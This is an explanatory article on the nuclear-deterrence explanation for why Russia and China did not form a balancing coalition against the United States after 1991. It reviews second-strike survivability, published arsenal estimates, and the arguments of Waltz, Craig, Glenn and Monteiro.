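# Nuclear deterrence as a reason major powers did not balance against the United States

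## The basic ideas of unipolarity, balancing and nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence is one of several explanations scholars of international relations give for why the major powers did not ally against the United States after the Cold War. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States was far stronger militarily than any other state. Balance-of-power theorists have long held that other states join forces against a state in that position. Russia and China objected to much of what the United States did in the following decades but formed no such coalition. According to the nuclear explanation, they had little need for one because each could already threaten to answer an attack on its survival with nuclear weapons.

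### A world with one pole

Scholars call a state a pole when it has an unusually large share of the world's resources for getting its way and does well on every component of power: population and territory, raw materials, economy, armed forces, and competent institutions. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) takes this definition from Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist whose 1979 book set much of the field's vocabulary. By the paper's count, the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950, and one by the 1990s. A system with a single pole is unipolar, and that pole is called the unipole.

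Unipolarity describes the distribution of resources and doesn't specify how far other states do as the unipole wishes. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro writes that if the unipole could control the external behavior of all other states, it would be a hegemon and the system would be a hierarchy. Under unipolarity, other states still run their own foreign policies. Because they can resist the unipole, alone or together, it makes sense to ask whether they will.

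In 2006, according to Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States accounted for 46 percent of world military spending. It spent about $529 billion, against $59 billion for Britain, the next largest spender, and $50 billion for China. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had raised the budget by then, so the American share was probably somewhat lower in the 1990s. The 2006 spending was about 4 percent of the country's economic output, compared with an average of nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970, so the United States could have spent a good deal more. Over roughly thirty years, it also spent more than three times as much on military research as all the countries of the European Union combined.

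The American lead was widest in power projection, the ability to send large forces far from home and keep them fighting there. The United States did so in Kuwait in 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999, and Ikenberry and colleagues judge it the only state able to project major military power across the globe. They add, however, that other powers could still contest American forces in or near their own homelands, especially where credible nuclear deterrence was involved.

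### Balancing, and the coalition that did not form

To balance is to build up enough strength to counter a state that threatens to dominate. In internal balancing, a state raises its own military power by spending more, recruiting more soldiers or developing better weapons. In external balancing, it allies with others against the stronger state. Christopher McCallion (2024) sets out the reasoning for why a concentration of power would lead other states to form a coalition in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy.

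Balance-of-power theory starts from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no world government protects states. A state that wants to stay independent must therefore protect itself. It cannot be sure what a stronger state intends, and even if it trusts that state's present government, it cannot know what the next one will do. Power is always unevenly spread, so some states will be too weak to hold out alone however much they arm. These states share an interest in avoiding domination by the strongest state, and they can combine their forces to make up for what each lacks. Allies need not like each other, and often they have not. Catholics have allied with Protestants, and capitalists with communists.

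The standard cases of balancing come from European history, where coalitions wore down the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars. All of these powers were trying to dominate one crowded continent with armies that could march into their neighbors' capitals. McCallion himself stresses that power weakens with distance and that states fear near threats more than far ones. The United States lies an ocean away from every other major power, so the European cases are an imperfect guide to how others should have reacted to it.

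During the Cold War, balancing was mostly internal, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on their own arms programs. Each had allies, but no third state was strong enough to shift the balance of power by changing sides. After 1991, no single state could hope to match the United States through its own arms programs for a long time, so states that wanted to balance it soon would have had to do so together.

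Monteiro recalls that the prevailing argument of the 1990s was that unipolarity would not last, and that Waltz and other structural realists (theorists who explain what states do by the distribution of power among them) thought new great powers would soon emerge and restore the balance. The United States gave other states reasons for alarm by going to war in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq between 1991 and 2003, yet nothing like the alliances against Napoleon or Hitler appeared. In 2009, Ikenberry and colleagues found that no other power had raised its overall capabilities enough to change its standing, and reported that the absence of balancing puzzled a number of scholars. Others denied that balancing was absent. Robert Pape, for example, argued that states had turned to "soft balancing", which means obstructing the unipole through diplomacy, international institutions and economic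 policy. Those efforts did not pool anyone's armed forces. Russia and China also went on improving their own militaries, which counts as internal balancing. The narrower question is why major powers with serious grievances against the United States did not form a military coalition to counter it.

Monteiro defines a "major power" as a state that is less powerful than the unipole but has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war against any attacker. His examples are the eight nuclear-armed states other than the United States. Japan counts as a minor power on this definition, even though it had the world's second-largest economy in 2006. The nuclear explanation depends on this distinction between states that can deter the unipole by themselves and states that cannot.

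### What survives a nuclear attack

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. It is secure when no attacker can expect to prevent it. An attacker would most naturally try to prevent it with a counterforce attack, which targets the opponent's nuclear forces instead of its cities. Survivability is how well those forces, and the command system that releases them, would withstand such an attack. It depends on the kind of weapon and on what the defender does in the first minutes of an attack.

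Some nuclear missiles stand in silos, underground shafts hardened with concrete and steel. A silo can survive anything but a close hit, but it cannot move, and an attacker will have known its position for years. Many modern missiles carry several warheads that can hit different targets, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces* that one such missile can threaten the missiles in up to ten silos. The side that shoots first could therefore destroy more missiles than it uses. A country under attack can avoid this loss through launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect the attack and before it lands. This is technically possible because long-range missiles take about half an hour to arrive, while Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that American and Russian missiles on high alert can leave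 5 to 15 minutes after an order. But leaders may then have to decide on nuclear war based on a warning that could be false.

Other missiles are mounted on trucks. A launcher parked in its garrison is no safer than the building around it, but once it drives off, the attacker has to find it. At 40 kilometers an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometers after one hour and about 20,000 after two, though the area is smaller in practice because these vehicles are heavy and keep mostly to roads. Mobile launchers survive as long as the attacker's information is out of date. If satellites or drones could follow them continuously, they would be little safer than silos, and more vulnerable to a near miss because nothing shields them.

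Submarines are the nuclear forces most likely to survive an attack. Water blocks radar and light, and a submarine on patrol has a whole ocean to hide in. Submarines in port are easy targets, so the ability to retaliate depends on how many are at sea. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, and each carries about 40 warheads. That is ample for retaliation, but sometimes only one is at sea. An enemy that managed to trail it from its base could end the British deterrent with a torpedo.

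Retaliation also depends on nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications and procedures by which leaders detect an attack and order a response. An attacker who killed the leaders, blinded the radars or cut the links to the submarines might leave hundreds of missiles intact but nobody able to fire them. *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, a short American University explainer by graduate student Anna Miskelley, adds cyber interference to these threats and warns that leaders who distrust their own command system may act rashly in a crisis instead of waiting. Arrangements vary between countries. According to Kristensen and Korda, China keeps the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers and is still developing an early-warning system. Such a force is less likely to launch by mistake, but after an attack someone has to bring the surviving warheads and missiles together.

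An attacker can be deterred even if it expects little of the other side's arsenal to survive. Suppose it aims two warheads at each of 100 missile silos, and each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. If the hits and misses are independent, each silo has a 1 percent chance (0.1 × 0.1) of surviving. The chance of destroying all 100 is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, and a single surviving missile can destroy a city. Against 20 silos, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves the attacker with nearly a one-in-five risk of retaliation. This doubt, called first-strike uncertainty, can protect even a state with a small arsenal and a second strike that is not strictly secure.

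When two rivals both have a secure second strike, each can destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither can save itself by striking first. This condition is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Most deterrence theorists, McCallion writes, believe that it gives both sides enormous reasons for caution and makes the balance of conventional forces matter less than it once did. However, Ikenberry and colleagues note that American investment, Russian decline and Chinese stasis had led some to question whether stable deterrence still existed between these countries, citing Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's 2006 article "The End of MAD?".

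A state can also threaten to retaliate on behalf of an ally, which is called extended deterrence. The United States promises this to its NATO allies and Japan, and it keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Europe. An enemy may doubt the promise, because keeping it would expose American cities to attack for the sake of foreign ones. Germany and Japan have still relied on it instead of building their own nuclear arsenals, so they had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the United States, which Russia and China did not have.

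### The arsenals

The table gives the number of warheads held by the five states that matter most to the question.

| State | 1991 | 2000 | Start of 2026, military stockpile | Start of 2026, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19,008 | 10,577 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 35,000 | 21,000 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 435 | 400 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 540 | 470 | 290 | 370 |
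| Britain | 300 | 185 | 225 | 225 |

The American figures for 1991 and 2000 are official figures from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) and exclude retired warheads. The early figures for the other four states are estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reproduced in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a page by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. The 2026 columns come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), who have since updated their estimates to the beginning of 2026.

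The early Russian numbers appear to include warheads awaiting disassembly, so they should be compared with 5,420, not 4,400. They may also be too high. *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table on the Atomic Archive website, lists about 18,000 Russian warheads in 1995, while Norris and Kristensen estimate 27,000. The early Chinese numbers are almost certainly too high. Norris and Kristensen halved their estimate for China from 400 to 200 in 2006 because they had new information, and the Atomic Archive table lists 234 for 1995. If 234 is closer to the truth, China's arsenal is now more than two and a half times as large as it was in the mid-1990s, and it was about the size of Britain's when the American lead was greatest.

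Even with these doubts, the arsenals were clearly unequal. In 2000, Russia could have lost nine-tenths of its warheads and still had more than China, France and Britain combined. China had a few hundred at most and kept most of them in storage, while the United States had more than ten thousand. But a second strike does not have to match the attacker's arsenal. In 2013, Kristensen and Norris estimated that China had about 250 warheads, and judged that every nuclear-armed state except possibly North Korea had enough weapons and delivery systems to inflict enormous destruction. The totals do not show whether enough of China's weapons would have survived an American attack.

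### Three explanations

Scholars give three main explanations for why no coalition formed against the United States. The preponderance explanation is that the American lead was too large to overcome. Monteiro quotes the political scientist William Wohlforth, who wrote in 1999 that lesser powers had reason to side with the United States as long as balancing remained prohibitively expensive. The benign-intent explanation is that other major powers did not see the United States as a threat. The nuclear explanation is that a secure second-strike capability gives a state the protection for which it once needed a coalition, so allies would have added little to the safety of Russia or China, which already had that capability.

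## Why a state that can retaliate may not need allies

The idea that a secure second strike can substitute for a coalition, or the substitution argument, has four premises:

1. States balance chiefly in order to survive.
2. The danger to their survival is conquest or coercion by the strongest state.
3. A secure second strike removes that danger, however weak the state's conventional forces are.
4. Allies add little to a secure second strike, because retaliation does not require matching the attacker's numbers and because an ally may not risk its own cities to keep a promise.

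If all four hold, a state with a secure second strike has no pressing reason to join a coalition, even against a much stronger state whose conduct it resents. Kenneth Waltz supplied much of the material for this argument, but as an article in E-International Relations points out, he did not think nuclear weapons erased the pressure to balance that comes from the global distribution of power. Lombard's undergraduate honours thesis, *Second-Strike Nuclear Forces and Neorealist Theory*, does conclude that second-strike arsenals remove the need to balance superior American military power. Nuno Monteiro and the historian Campbell Craig have built the idea into theories of unipolarity.

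### Survival as the motive

Balance-of-power theorists assume that every state wants at least to survive, because a conquered state can pursue no other goal. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, therefore puts security first among the things a state must provide for itself. Alliances are one way to get security, so a state that finds a better way should lose interest in them.

John Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks great powers seek dominance, agrees that states want above all to survive. But he holds, as Lombard reports, that more relative power always brings more security. A state that believed this would still want to reduce American power even after its own missiles were safe from attack, and it might want allies to help. Waltz replies that a country relying on deterrence doesn't need extra territory to absorb an invasion, so it has no need to fight for security. Ariel Ilan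 Roth, who traced both men's writings over several decades, found that Waltz came to think nuclear weapons gave their owners absolute security, while Mearsheimer was more ambivalent about how well they deter. The two theorists therefore disagree more about whether the threat of retaliation works than about what states want.

States also want influence, prestige and disputed land. Lombard excludes these motives by definition, counting military effort as balancing only if survival is at stake, so the Indian and Pakistani forces facing each other over Kashmir are not balancing. This definition makes the premise true but useless, because scholars would still have to explain why no coalition formed to push the United States out of East Asia. To be useful, the premise must be that major powers have historically usually accepted the burdens of a military coalition only when they feared for their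 independence. The coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler, who overthrew governments and occupied capitals, fit this claim well. The claim leaves open whether lesser interests could have motivated a coalition after 1991, since a second strike protects them much less reliably.

### The source of the danger

Stephen Walt, another American realist, argues that states balance against the country that threatens them most, even if another is stronger. As Lombard summarizes his theory, states judge the threat from a possible enemy by its total power, distance, offensive forces and apparent intentions. Western Europe sided with the stronger United States in the Cold War because the Soviet Union was nearer and looked more hostile. By the same reasoning, Russia and China, which share a long land border, might have worried more about each other in the 1990s than about the United States, which is across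 an ocean.

Nuclear weapons would still have made allies less necessary, since an arsenal that deters Washington can usually deter a neighbor too. But Walt's point matters for deciding which explanation is right. If Moscow and Beijing had little fear of the United States, they would not have formed a coalition against it even without nuclear weapons, and the benign-intent explanation would be enough. The nuclear explanation holds only if Russian and Chinese leaders saw some real danger in American power and thought their arsenals protected them from it.

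A dominant state might also use threats to get its way without invading anyone. Waltz thinks nuclear weapons are poor tools for this, but that such threats may have worked under two conditions. One is a nuclear monopoly, which the United States had in 1946, when Truman's threats may have helped get Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan. The other is a conventional war in which the threatening state has already lost many soldiers, as the United States had in Korea by 1953. Otherwise, he argues, no one will believe a state's nuclear threat if carrying it out would endanger that state.

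Nuclear weapons are less useful against economic pressure than against military threats. Lombard argues that a state's survival can also depend on its economy, which has no sure protection, and that nuclear powers therefore still have to balance American economic strength. This limits the premise that a state that can retaliate may not need allies to military danger, which is enough to support an argument about military coalitions.

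### How retaliation makes up for a weak army

A state can dissuade an attacker by building defenses so strong that the attack would fail, or by threatening a punishment that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Waltz uses "deterrence" only for the threat of punishment. A purely deterrent force cannot stop an invasion, but a country whose army would lose every battle can still deter an invader by threatening to destroy its cities. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, Waltz writes that no state can build a conventional defense against the United States, and that only nuclear weapons can dissuade it from imposing its will on others.

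In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, explains why a stronger army would not make such a war worth fighting. He distinguishes between ending a war better off than before and ending it better off than if one had given in. Britain and France did not profit from the Second World War, but it made sense for them to fight because they fared better than they would have under a Nazi victory. An all-out nuclear war would leave both sides worse off by either standard. It could also be over in days or even hours, leaving little time to bargain once the damage becomes clear. Because even a small clash might grow into an all-out war, an attacker cannot safely use a local advantage against something the defender cares about deeply.

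Walt, who has doubts about the theory, puts its central claim in plain words in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*: a state with a secure second strike can deter attack by threatening to make the aggressor's losses outweigh its gains. Written as a condition, this is

R × D > G

where R is the chance, as the attacker judges it, that retaliation arrives, D is the damage it would do, and G is what the attacker gains by attacking. G has to include anything the attacker would lose by holding back. Jervis notes that a state may sensibly start a war it expects to lose if it thinks that peace would be worse.

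Suppose, in invented units, that D is 100 and G is 10. If R is 0.9, the attacker faces an expected loss of 90 for a gain of 10, so it does not attack. If the defender's army collapsed, the attacker could take the whole country instead of a province, and G would rise to 50. The expected loss would still be 90, so the attacker still would not attack. An ally would not change that decision either. It might raise R to 0.95 by offering to retaliate too, or use its own army to cut G from 10 to 5, but the attacker's expected loss already exceeded its gain without the ally.

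The attacker breaks even when R equals G divided by D, which is 0.1 here. Below that, the condition fails. At R = 0.05, for example, the attacker expects to lose 5 and gain 10, so the state facing attack might have good reason to look for allies.

The arithmetic assumes that leaders care only about average outcomes, and real leaders probably don't. Waltz thinks that they avoid any real risk of catastrophe, so a chance of retaliation well below 0.1 might still deter them. Others may be harder to deter, so no single value of R is safe against every opponent. Lombard suggests that the Soviet Union, which had lost some 20 million people in the Second World War, might have accepted losing one or two cities to defeat the United States.

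### Would anyone really retaliate?

R depends both on how many missiles survive and on whether someone orders their launch. Critics of deterrence have long doubted that anyone would. Once an attack has happened, the threat of retaliation has already failed. Destroying the enemy's cities would not undo the damage, and it would give the enemy a reason to fire its remaining weapons. A ruthless attacker might expect its victim to see this and give in.

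Waltz answers that the critics focus on the victim's decision when they should focus on the attacker's. In a conventional world, a country can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably win. Against a nuclear opponent it would have to be sure, because it risks losing everything. Deterrence, he writes, requires "uncertainty of response, not certainty." The invented numbers illustrate his point. If surviving weapons have a 95 percent chance of getting through but the attacker sees only one chance in five that the victim's leaders will fire them, R falls to 0.19. The expected loss is then 19, still almost twice the gain. Waltz adds that a state will usually care more about keeping its own territory than an attacker cares about taking it. He also thinks weak states have an advantage, because they could lose so much so quickly in a conventional war that others will readily believe they would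 use nuclear weapons as a last resort.

Waltz's test case was China facing the Soviet Union. A 1979 study published under the pseudonym Justin Galen estimated that China had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers, and judged that the Soviet Union had located nearly all of them. Waltz thought this was not enough, because to attack, Soviet leaders would have needed an objective worth the loss of Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and they could not have been sure that Moscow would survive. Avery Goldstein, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar view from the policies of China, Britain and France in *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century* (2000). He argues that badly outgunned states can rely on deterrence even when their forces are vulnerable and carrying out their threats would be irrational.

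These replies make a persuasive case that an attacker would fear the unknown, but they don't guarantee that R is high. Early in the missile age, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that even many bombs might fail to deter, because one old atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern bombers and missiles on the ground.

The behavior of nuclear-armed states raises a more difficult objection. In his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, Jervis predicted that if nuclear weapons worked as the theory said, crises would be rare and political outcomes would depend little on either the nuclear or the conventional balance. Thirty years later, in a *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Francis Gavin, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald pointed out that many leaders had not acted as though they believed this.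 They had kept large conventional armies, pursued missile defenses and planned counterforce attacks. Austin Long, another contributor, asked why the Soviet Union felt deeply insecure in the 1980s despite having tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

Jervis partly anticipated this, since he thought that planners went on applying pre-nuclear ideas to weapons that had made those ideas obsolete. That may save his account of what nuclear weapons imply, but it helps the substitution argument less, because that argument has to explain what governments did. If Russian or Chinese leaders failed to see that their arsenals made them safe, they would still have wanted allies. Tannenwald's own defense of the theory is more useful. When leaders came close to nuclear war, they stepped back, so they at least believed that the other side might retaliate. They could believe this and still buy more tanks as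 a precaution, because an extra armored division is a smaller burden than a binding commitment to fight another country's wars.

### What an ally could add

Weak states can pool their armies, but Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear forces "do not add up". The quality of warheads, delivery systems, detection and command matters more than the size of the force, so combining two mediocre arsenals doesn't produce a good one. Governments also wouldn't merge their arsenals completely, because firing could be suicidal and no country will leave that decision to another. Waltz was writing about European states that hoped to match the superpowers, but Russia and China would have faced the same difficulty.

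States that could retaliate also had less need to match a rival's arsenal, because an attacker's extra warheads cannot protect its cities from the other side's surviving warheads. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of Waltz's later work, quotes him as saying that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one". By contrast, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, called small nuclear forces dangerous, expensive, likely to become obsolete and lacking in credibility.

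Waltz also called internal balancing "more reliable and precise" than external balancing, because a government is less likely to misjudge its own strength than the strength and loyalty of a coalition. He was writing about the two superpowers, so it doesn't follow that every state can do without allies. But the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack extends the advantage of self-reliance to weaker countries, which could never have matched a superpower's army. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons offer their owners "the possibility of security at reasonable cost".

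West Europeans began to doubt the American promise of extended deterrence as soon as the Soviet Union could strike American cities. Hugh Gaitskell, then leader of the British opposition, said that Britain's wish for its own bomb came largely from such doubts. Yet Waltz considered European anxiety exaggerated. He wrote that the United States "might well retaliate" for a major Soviet attack on a NATO country, and that this possibility was enough to deter one.

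Even a doubtful promise from an ally can deter an attack if a small chance of retaliation is enough, which seems to contradict the substitution argument. But the inequality implies that such a promise matters much more to a state that cannot retaliate on its own. Suppose an ally has one chance in five of retaliating, independently of what the defender does. For a state with no nuclear weapons, the promise raises R from zero to 0.2 and the attacker's expected loss from zero to 20. If G is 10, the state is open to attack without the promise and safe with it. For a state that already has an R of 0.9, the same promise raises R only to 0.92, so it is nearly worthless.

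The main argument against needing allies should therefore be that they are redundant, with their unreliability as a secondary point. This argument also depends on R already being high. Waltz observed that Soviet leaders considering a move in Europe had to worry about British and French retaliation as well as American, which strengthened deterrence. Separate arsenals can therefore reinforce each other without being merged, although this adds little for a country that is already safe.

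### Britain, France and China

During the Cold War, three middle-ranking powers, Britain, France and China, discounted the protection a superpower could give them and built their own nuclear forces. Economists who study alliances would have expected them to save their money. If a superpower's arsenal deters attacks on the whole alliance, a smaller member benefits whether or not it pays, so it has a strong incentive to ride free. Goldstein (1995), in *Discounting the free ride*, notes that this incentive should have been especially strong in the early Cold War, when both superpowers had large arsenals that they could easily have used on behalf of allies.

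British officials had decided before the end of the Second World War that they could not rely entirely on the United States for the bomb. They feared that the United States might abandon them and, during the Korean War, that General MacArthur might drag them into a larger conflict. France made its first key decision to fund nuclear weapons in December 1954, the same year the United States refused to intervene to save the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, said that China would build nuclear weapons even if its people had to pawn their trousers. China had Soviet technical help under six agreements signed between 1955 and 1958, but Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed the weapons program, warned that depending on foreigners would leave the country open to manipulation.

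These cases are good evidence that governments distrust an ally's promise of nuclear retaliation on their behalf. They are weaker evidence for the substitution argument, which holds that nuclear weapons made allies unnecessary. Goldstein shows instead that doubts about their allies led states to build nuclear weapons. Britain and France stayed in the Western alliance after they had the bomb. Waltz explains that they still depended on the United States because they were weak in conventional arms and economically vulnerable. Even their nuclear programs were not fully independent. Britain put its own warheads on American submarine missiles, and the United States covertly gave France technical help.

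China's record is mixed. It tested its first bomb in 1964, after its alliance with Moscow had broken down, and it found no new nuclear protector. But in the 1970s it could deliver few weapons over long distances and regarded the Soviet Union as its main enemy. It moved closer to the United States and urged NATO to grow stronger so that Soviet forces would have to stay in the west. In the 1980s, as Goldstein records, Chinese analysts grew less worried about Soviet power in the Far East, and Beijing felt freer to object to American support for Taiwan. China's missiles were also improving, so the change could reflect a better deterrent, a smaller threat or both, and the timing alone does not show which.

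## The nuclear argument in theories of unipolarity

Kenneth Waltz believed that a state able to retaliate had little to fear from a stronger one. He also believed that other states would eventually balance American power. He restated this view in his 2000 article "Structural Realism after the Cold War", when the United States had been the only superpower for almost a decade. He wrote that scholars could use balance-of-power theory to predict that a new balance would form, but not when.

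These beliefs are in tension, because Russia and China had no pressing reason to restore the balance of power if their arsenals already kept them safe.

One way to reconcile them is to ask which states Waltz expected to do the balancing. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*, a debate published by the scholarly network H-Diplo, Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015) write that Waltz assumed in 1993 that Japan and Germany would become normal great powers. Neither has nuclear weapons, so neither could protect itself as he thought Russia and China could. But in 2000 his candidates for balancing also included nuclear-armed China.

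Another way to resolve the contradiction is to assume that secure states still pursue goals beyond survival. Waltz wrote in 1979 that states can safely seek "tranquility, profit, and power" only when they do not fear for their survival. A secure China might then have balanced against the United States for profit or power. But this assumption weakens the prediction. Waltz could say only that a balance might return, because states do not need more influence in the way they need to survive.

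### Craig's amendment and Glenn's reply

By 2008, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth had worked out a full version of the preponderance explanation, in which geography and the distribution of power dissuade potential rivals from balancing, however they feel about the United States. Campbell Craig (2009), in *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution*, argued that this account would explain much more if it included the logic of nuclear deterrence. The two ideas are compatible. A large American lead makes balancing slow and expensive, but states that feared conquest have made enormous sacrifices to avoid it. If Russia and China had no such fear, the same sacrifices would have gained them very little.

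Craig disagreed with Brooks and Wohlforth about policy. They recommended that the United States keep its lead indefinitely and use it magnanimously, but Craig thinks the danger of nuclear war undermines this advice. In an interview with E-International Relations, he quoted the novelist Martin Amis, who observed that deterrence would have to last until the sun dies, and that it cannot. At a hypothetical 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, the world would have about a 37 percent chance of getting through a century without one. Craig concludes that the logical solution is a world government, however utopian that sounds.

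But Craig's objection applies to any arrangement among nuclear-armed states. Two or five equal nuclear powers would have no obvious way to escape the same risk. One can therefore accept his explanation of why no major power balanced against the United States and still reject his argument for a world state.

John Glenn (2011), in *The flawed logic of a MAD man*, replied that Craig had reduced a state's security to that of its territory. States also have security interests that Glenn calls secondary, and he thinks states still build conventional forces against a stronger power to protect those interests. He expected a balance of power to return and wrote that it had not yet done so because no country or coalition was quite able to restore it.

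Glenn is right that secondary interests give even a state safe from invasion a reason to arm. But they give it a weaker reason to join a coalition, because they are mostly local. Russia, for example, has no claim to Taiwan, and China has none in Ukraine.

The rest of Glenn's reply is less convincing as a defense of balance-of-power theory. If no state balanced because none was strong enough, the American lead explains the outcome by itself, and it hardly matters whether nuclear weapons had also removed the need to balance. Like Waltz's forecast, Glenn's has no date, so another decade without a balance would not count against it.

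Other theorists also connected unipolarity with nuclear weapons. Daniel Deudney wrote the chapter "Unipolarity and Nuclear Weapons" for *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity* (2011). Monteiro (2013), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, cites it in support of the view that a state can now be safe without matching the strongest power. In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), John Ikenberry wrote that "deterrence replaces alliance counterbalancing." He added that nuclear weapons make the American-led order harder to overturn, because great powers can no longer fight the kind of war that ended earlier orders. If he is right, a coalition against the United States would have been of little use to Russia and China even if they had wanted one.

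### Monteiro's theory

Nuno Monteiro developed the argument most fully in a 2014 book. He distinguishes balancing, which a state does to protect itself, from a balance of power, which is a condition of the whole system. Before nuclear weapons, balancing tended to produce a balance of power, because a state was not safe until it or its alliance was about as strong as its strongest rival. A state with a nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack becomes safe much sooner and can then stop balancing. On this account, China balanced by acquiring its few hundred warheads, and every major power may have balanced successfully even though the United States remained far ahead of them all.

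Monteiro thinks it would be futile at best for a nuclear power to try to match a nuclear rival's conventional forces as well. It might be dangerous, because the rival could see the build-up as preparation for an attack and act first. Citing Robert Jervis, he also writes that nuclear weapons make alliances less important by guaranteeing survival, and that it is "senseless" for states to pool their forces against a power that could destroy them anyway.

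That last remark is too broad, because West Germany gained a great deal from its alliance with the United States even though the Soviet Union could have destroyed it. Monteiro's first reason, that a nuclear power's own arsenal already protects it, is better.

Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that whether a unipole keeps its lead depends on two variables, one of which is the expected cost of a war between the unipole and a challenger. That cost depends on military technology. Without nuclear weapons, other states arm and ally until they match the unipole, and its lead soon disappears. Nuclear weapons make the cost of war with the unipole "terrifically high", which leaves far fewer disputes worth a military challenge. A lasting lead is therefore possible but not guaranteed.

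The other variable is the strategy of the unipole, which can accommodate the economic growth of rising powers or try to contain it by disrupting their trade, investment or supplies of raw materials. The unipole also has three military options in each region: defend the status quo (defensive dominance), try to revise it further in its own favor (offensive dominance), or stay out (disengagement). The table shows what Monteiro expects from each combination when the rising powers have nuclear weapons.

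| Military strategy | If the unipole accommodates growth | If the unipole contains growth |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | Rising powers stop once they can deter attack, and the unipole's lead can last | Rising powers build up conventional forces and challenge the lead |
| Offensive dominance | Rising powers in the affected region build up and challenge the lead | Rising powers build up and challenge the lead |
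| Disengagement | Major powers arm against one another and eventually erase the lead | Major powers arm against one another and eventually erase the lead |

Only the first combination preserves the unipole's lead. Monteiro calls it defensive accommodation and recommends it to the United States. He admits that, under this strategy, other economies may overtake the American one and the United States will often have to fight minor powers that defy it. By his count, the United States was at war for fourteen of the twenty-four years after the Cold War.

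Containment matters so much in the theory because Monteiro assumes that states also seek wealth, which they need to remain viable in the long run. A nuclear arsenal can prevent invasion in the short term, but it cannot stop a rival from gradually weakening the economy that funds it. A contained state would therefore build conventional forces to make containment riskier and more expensive for the unipole. Monteiro even allows that war between nuclear powers might become rational if containment reduced the target's growth enough. In terms of the inequality R × D > G, containment raises G for the target, since the target now loses more by holding back.

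Monteiro also thinks it mattered that the United States became the unipole through the sudden collapse of its only competitor. If Washington had deliberately sought such a lead, he writes, even nuclear-armed states would probably have balanced against it, because they would have seen the attempt as aggressive. This partly concedes the benign-intent explanation. However, American officials soon wanted to keep the lead the Soviet collapse had given them. A draft Pentagon planning document called for deterring potential competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". The New York Times published excerpts in March 1992, and no coalition formed in response.

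China is Monteiro's main case. In his 2013 outline of *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, he writes that China's relatively small nuclear arsenal guaranteed its survival, that American accommodation made its rapid growth possible, and that Beijing chose not to turn that growth into a global arms competition. By 2015, China's economy was larger relative to the American one than the Soviet economy had ever been, yet China was still a regional military power. Monteiro also cites this contrast as evidence against the preponderance explanation, but he accepts that two decades of evidence are too little for a definitive test.

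The theory also implies that after 1991, a minor power at odds with the United States could neither deter it nor find a great power for protection. Monteiro calls this "extreme self-help" and expects such states to seek nuclear weapons. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that none of it would have happened if his country still had the Soviets as its patron. The substitution argument implies that a state with no nuclear deterrent would react this way.

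Michael Beckley, a reviewer in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, objects that no country had started a new nuclear weapons program since 1991. Monteiro replies that most if not all of the states he has in mind (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea) already had programs by then. His reply is plausible, but it means unipolarity can explain at most why these states continued their programs.

### Does safety make a state restrained?

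Beckley also argues that if nuclear deterrence is as solid as Monteiro claims, the world is safe for conventional war, because neither side expects the fighting to become nuclear. He cites Avery Goldstein, who judged that Chinese leaders apparently believe this and are investing heavily in the means to strike first and win short conventional wars. Such forces could serve China's goals of ending Taiwan's separate status, enforcing its territorial claims against half a dozen countries, weakening the ring of American alliances around its coast, and securing the sea routes that carry its imports.

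Monteiro stressed that China had kept its military spending at about 2 percent of economic output for decades. Beckley found this trivial in such a fast-growing economy, since the defense budget had still risen by 170 percent in ten years. Both figures can be right, because a constant share of an economy that grows by 170 percent also grows by 170 percent. The share is a fair measure of a government's effort, but China's neighbors have to face the forces that the total buys. Beckley adds that the United States spent only 1 percent of its output on defense in the late nineteenth century, when it pushed the other great powers out of the Western Hemisphere.

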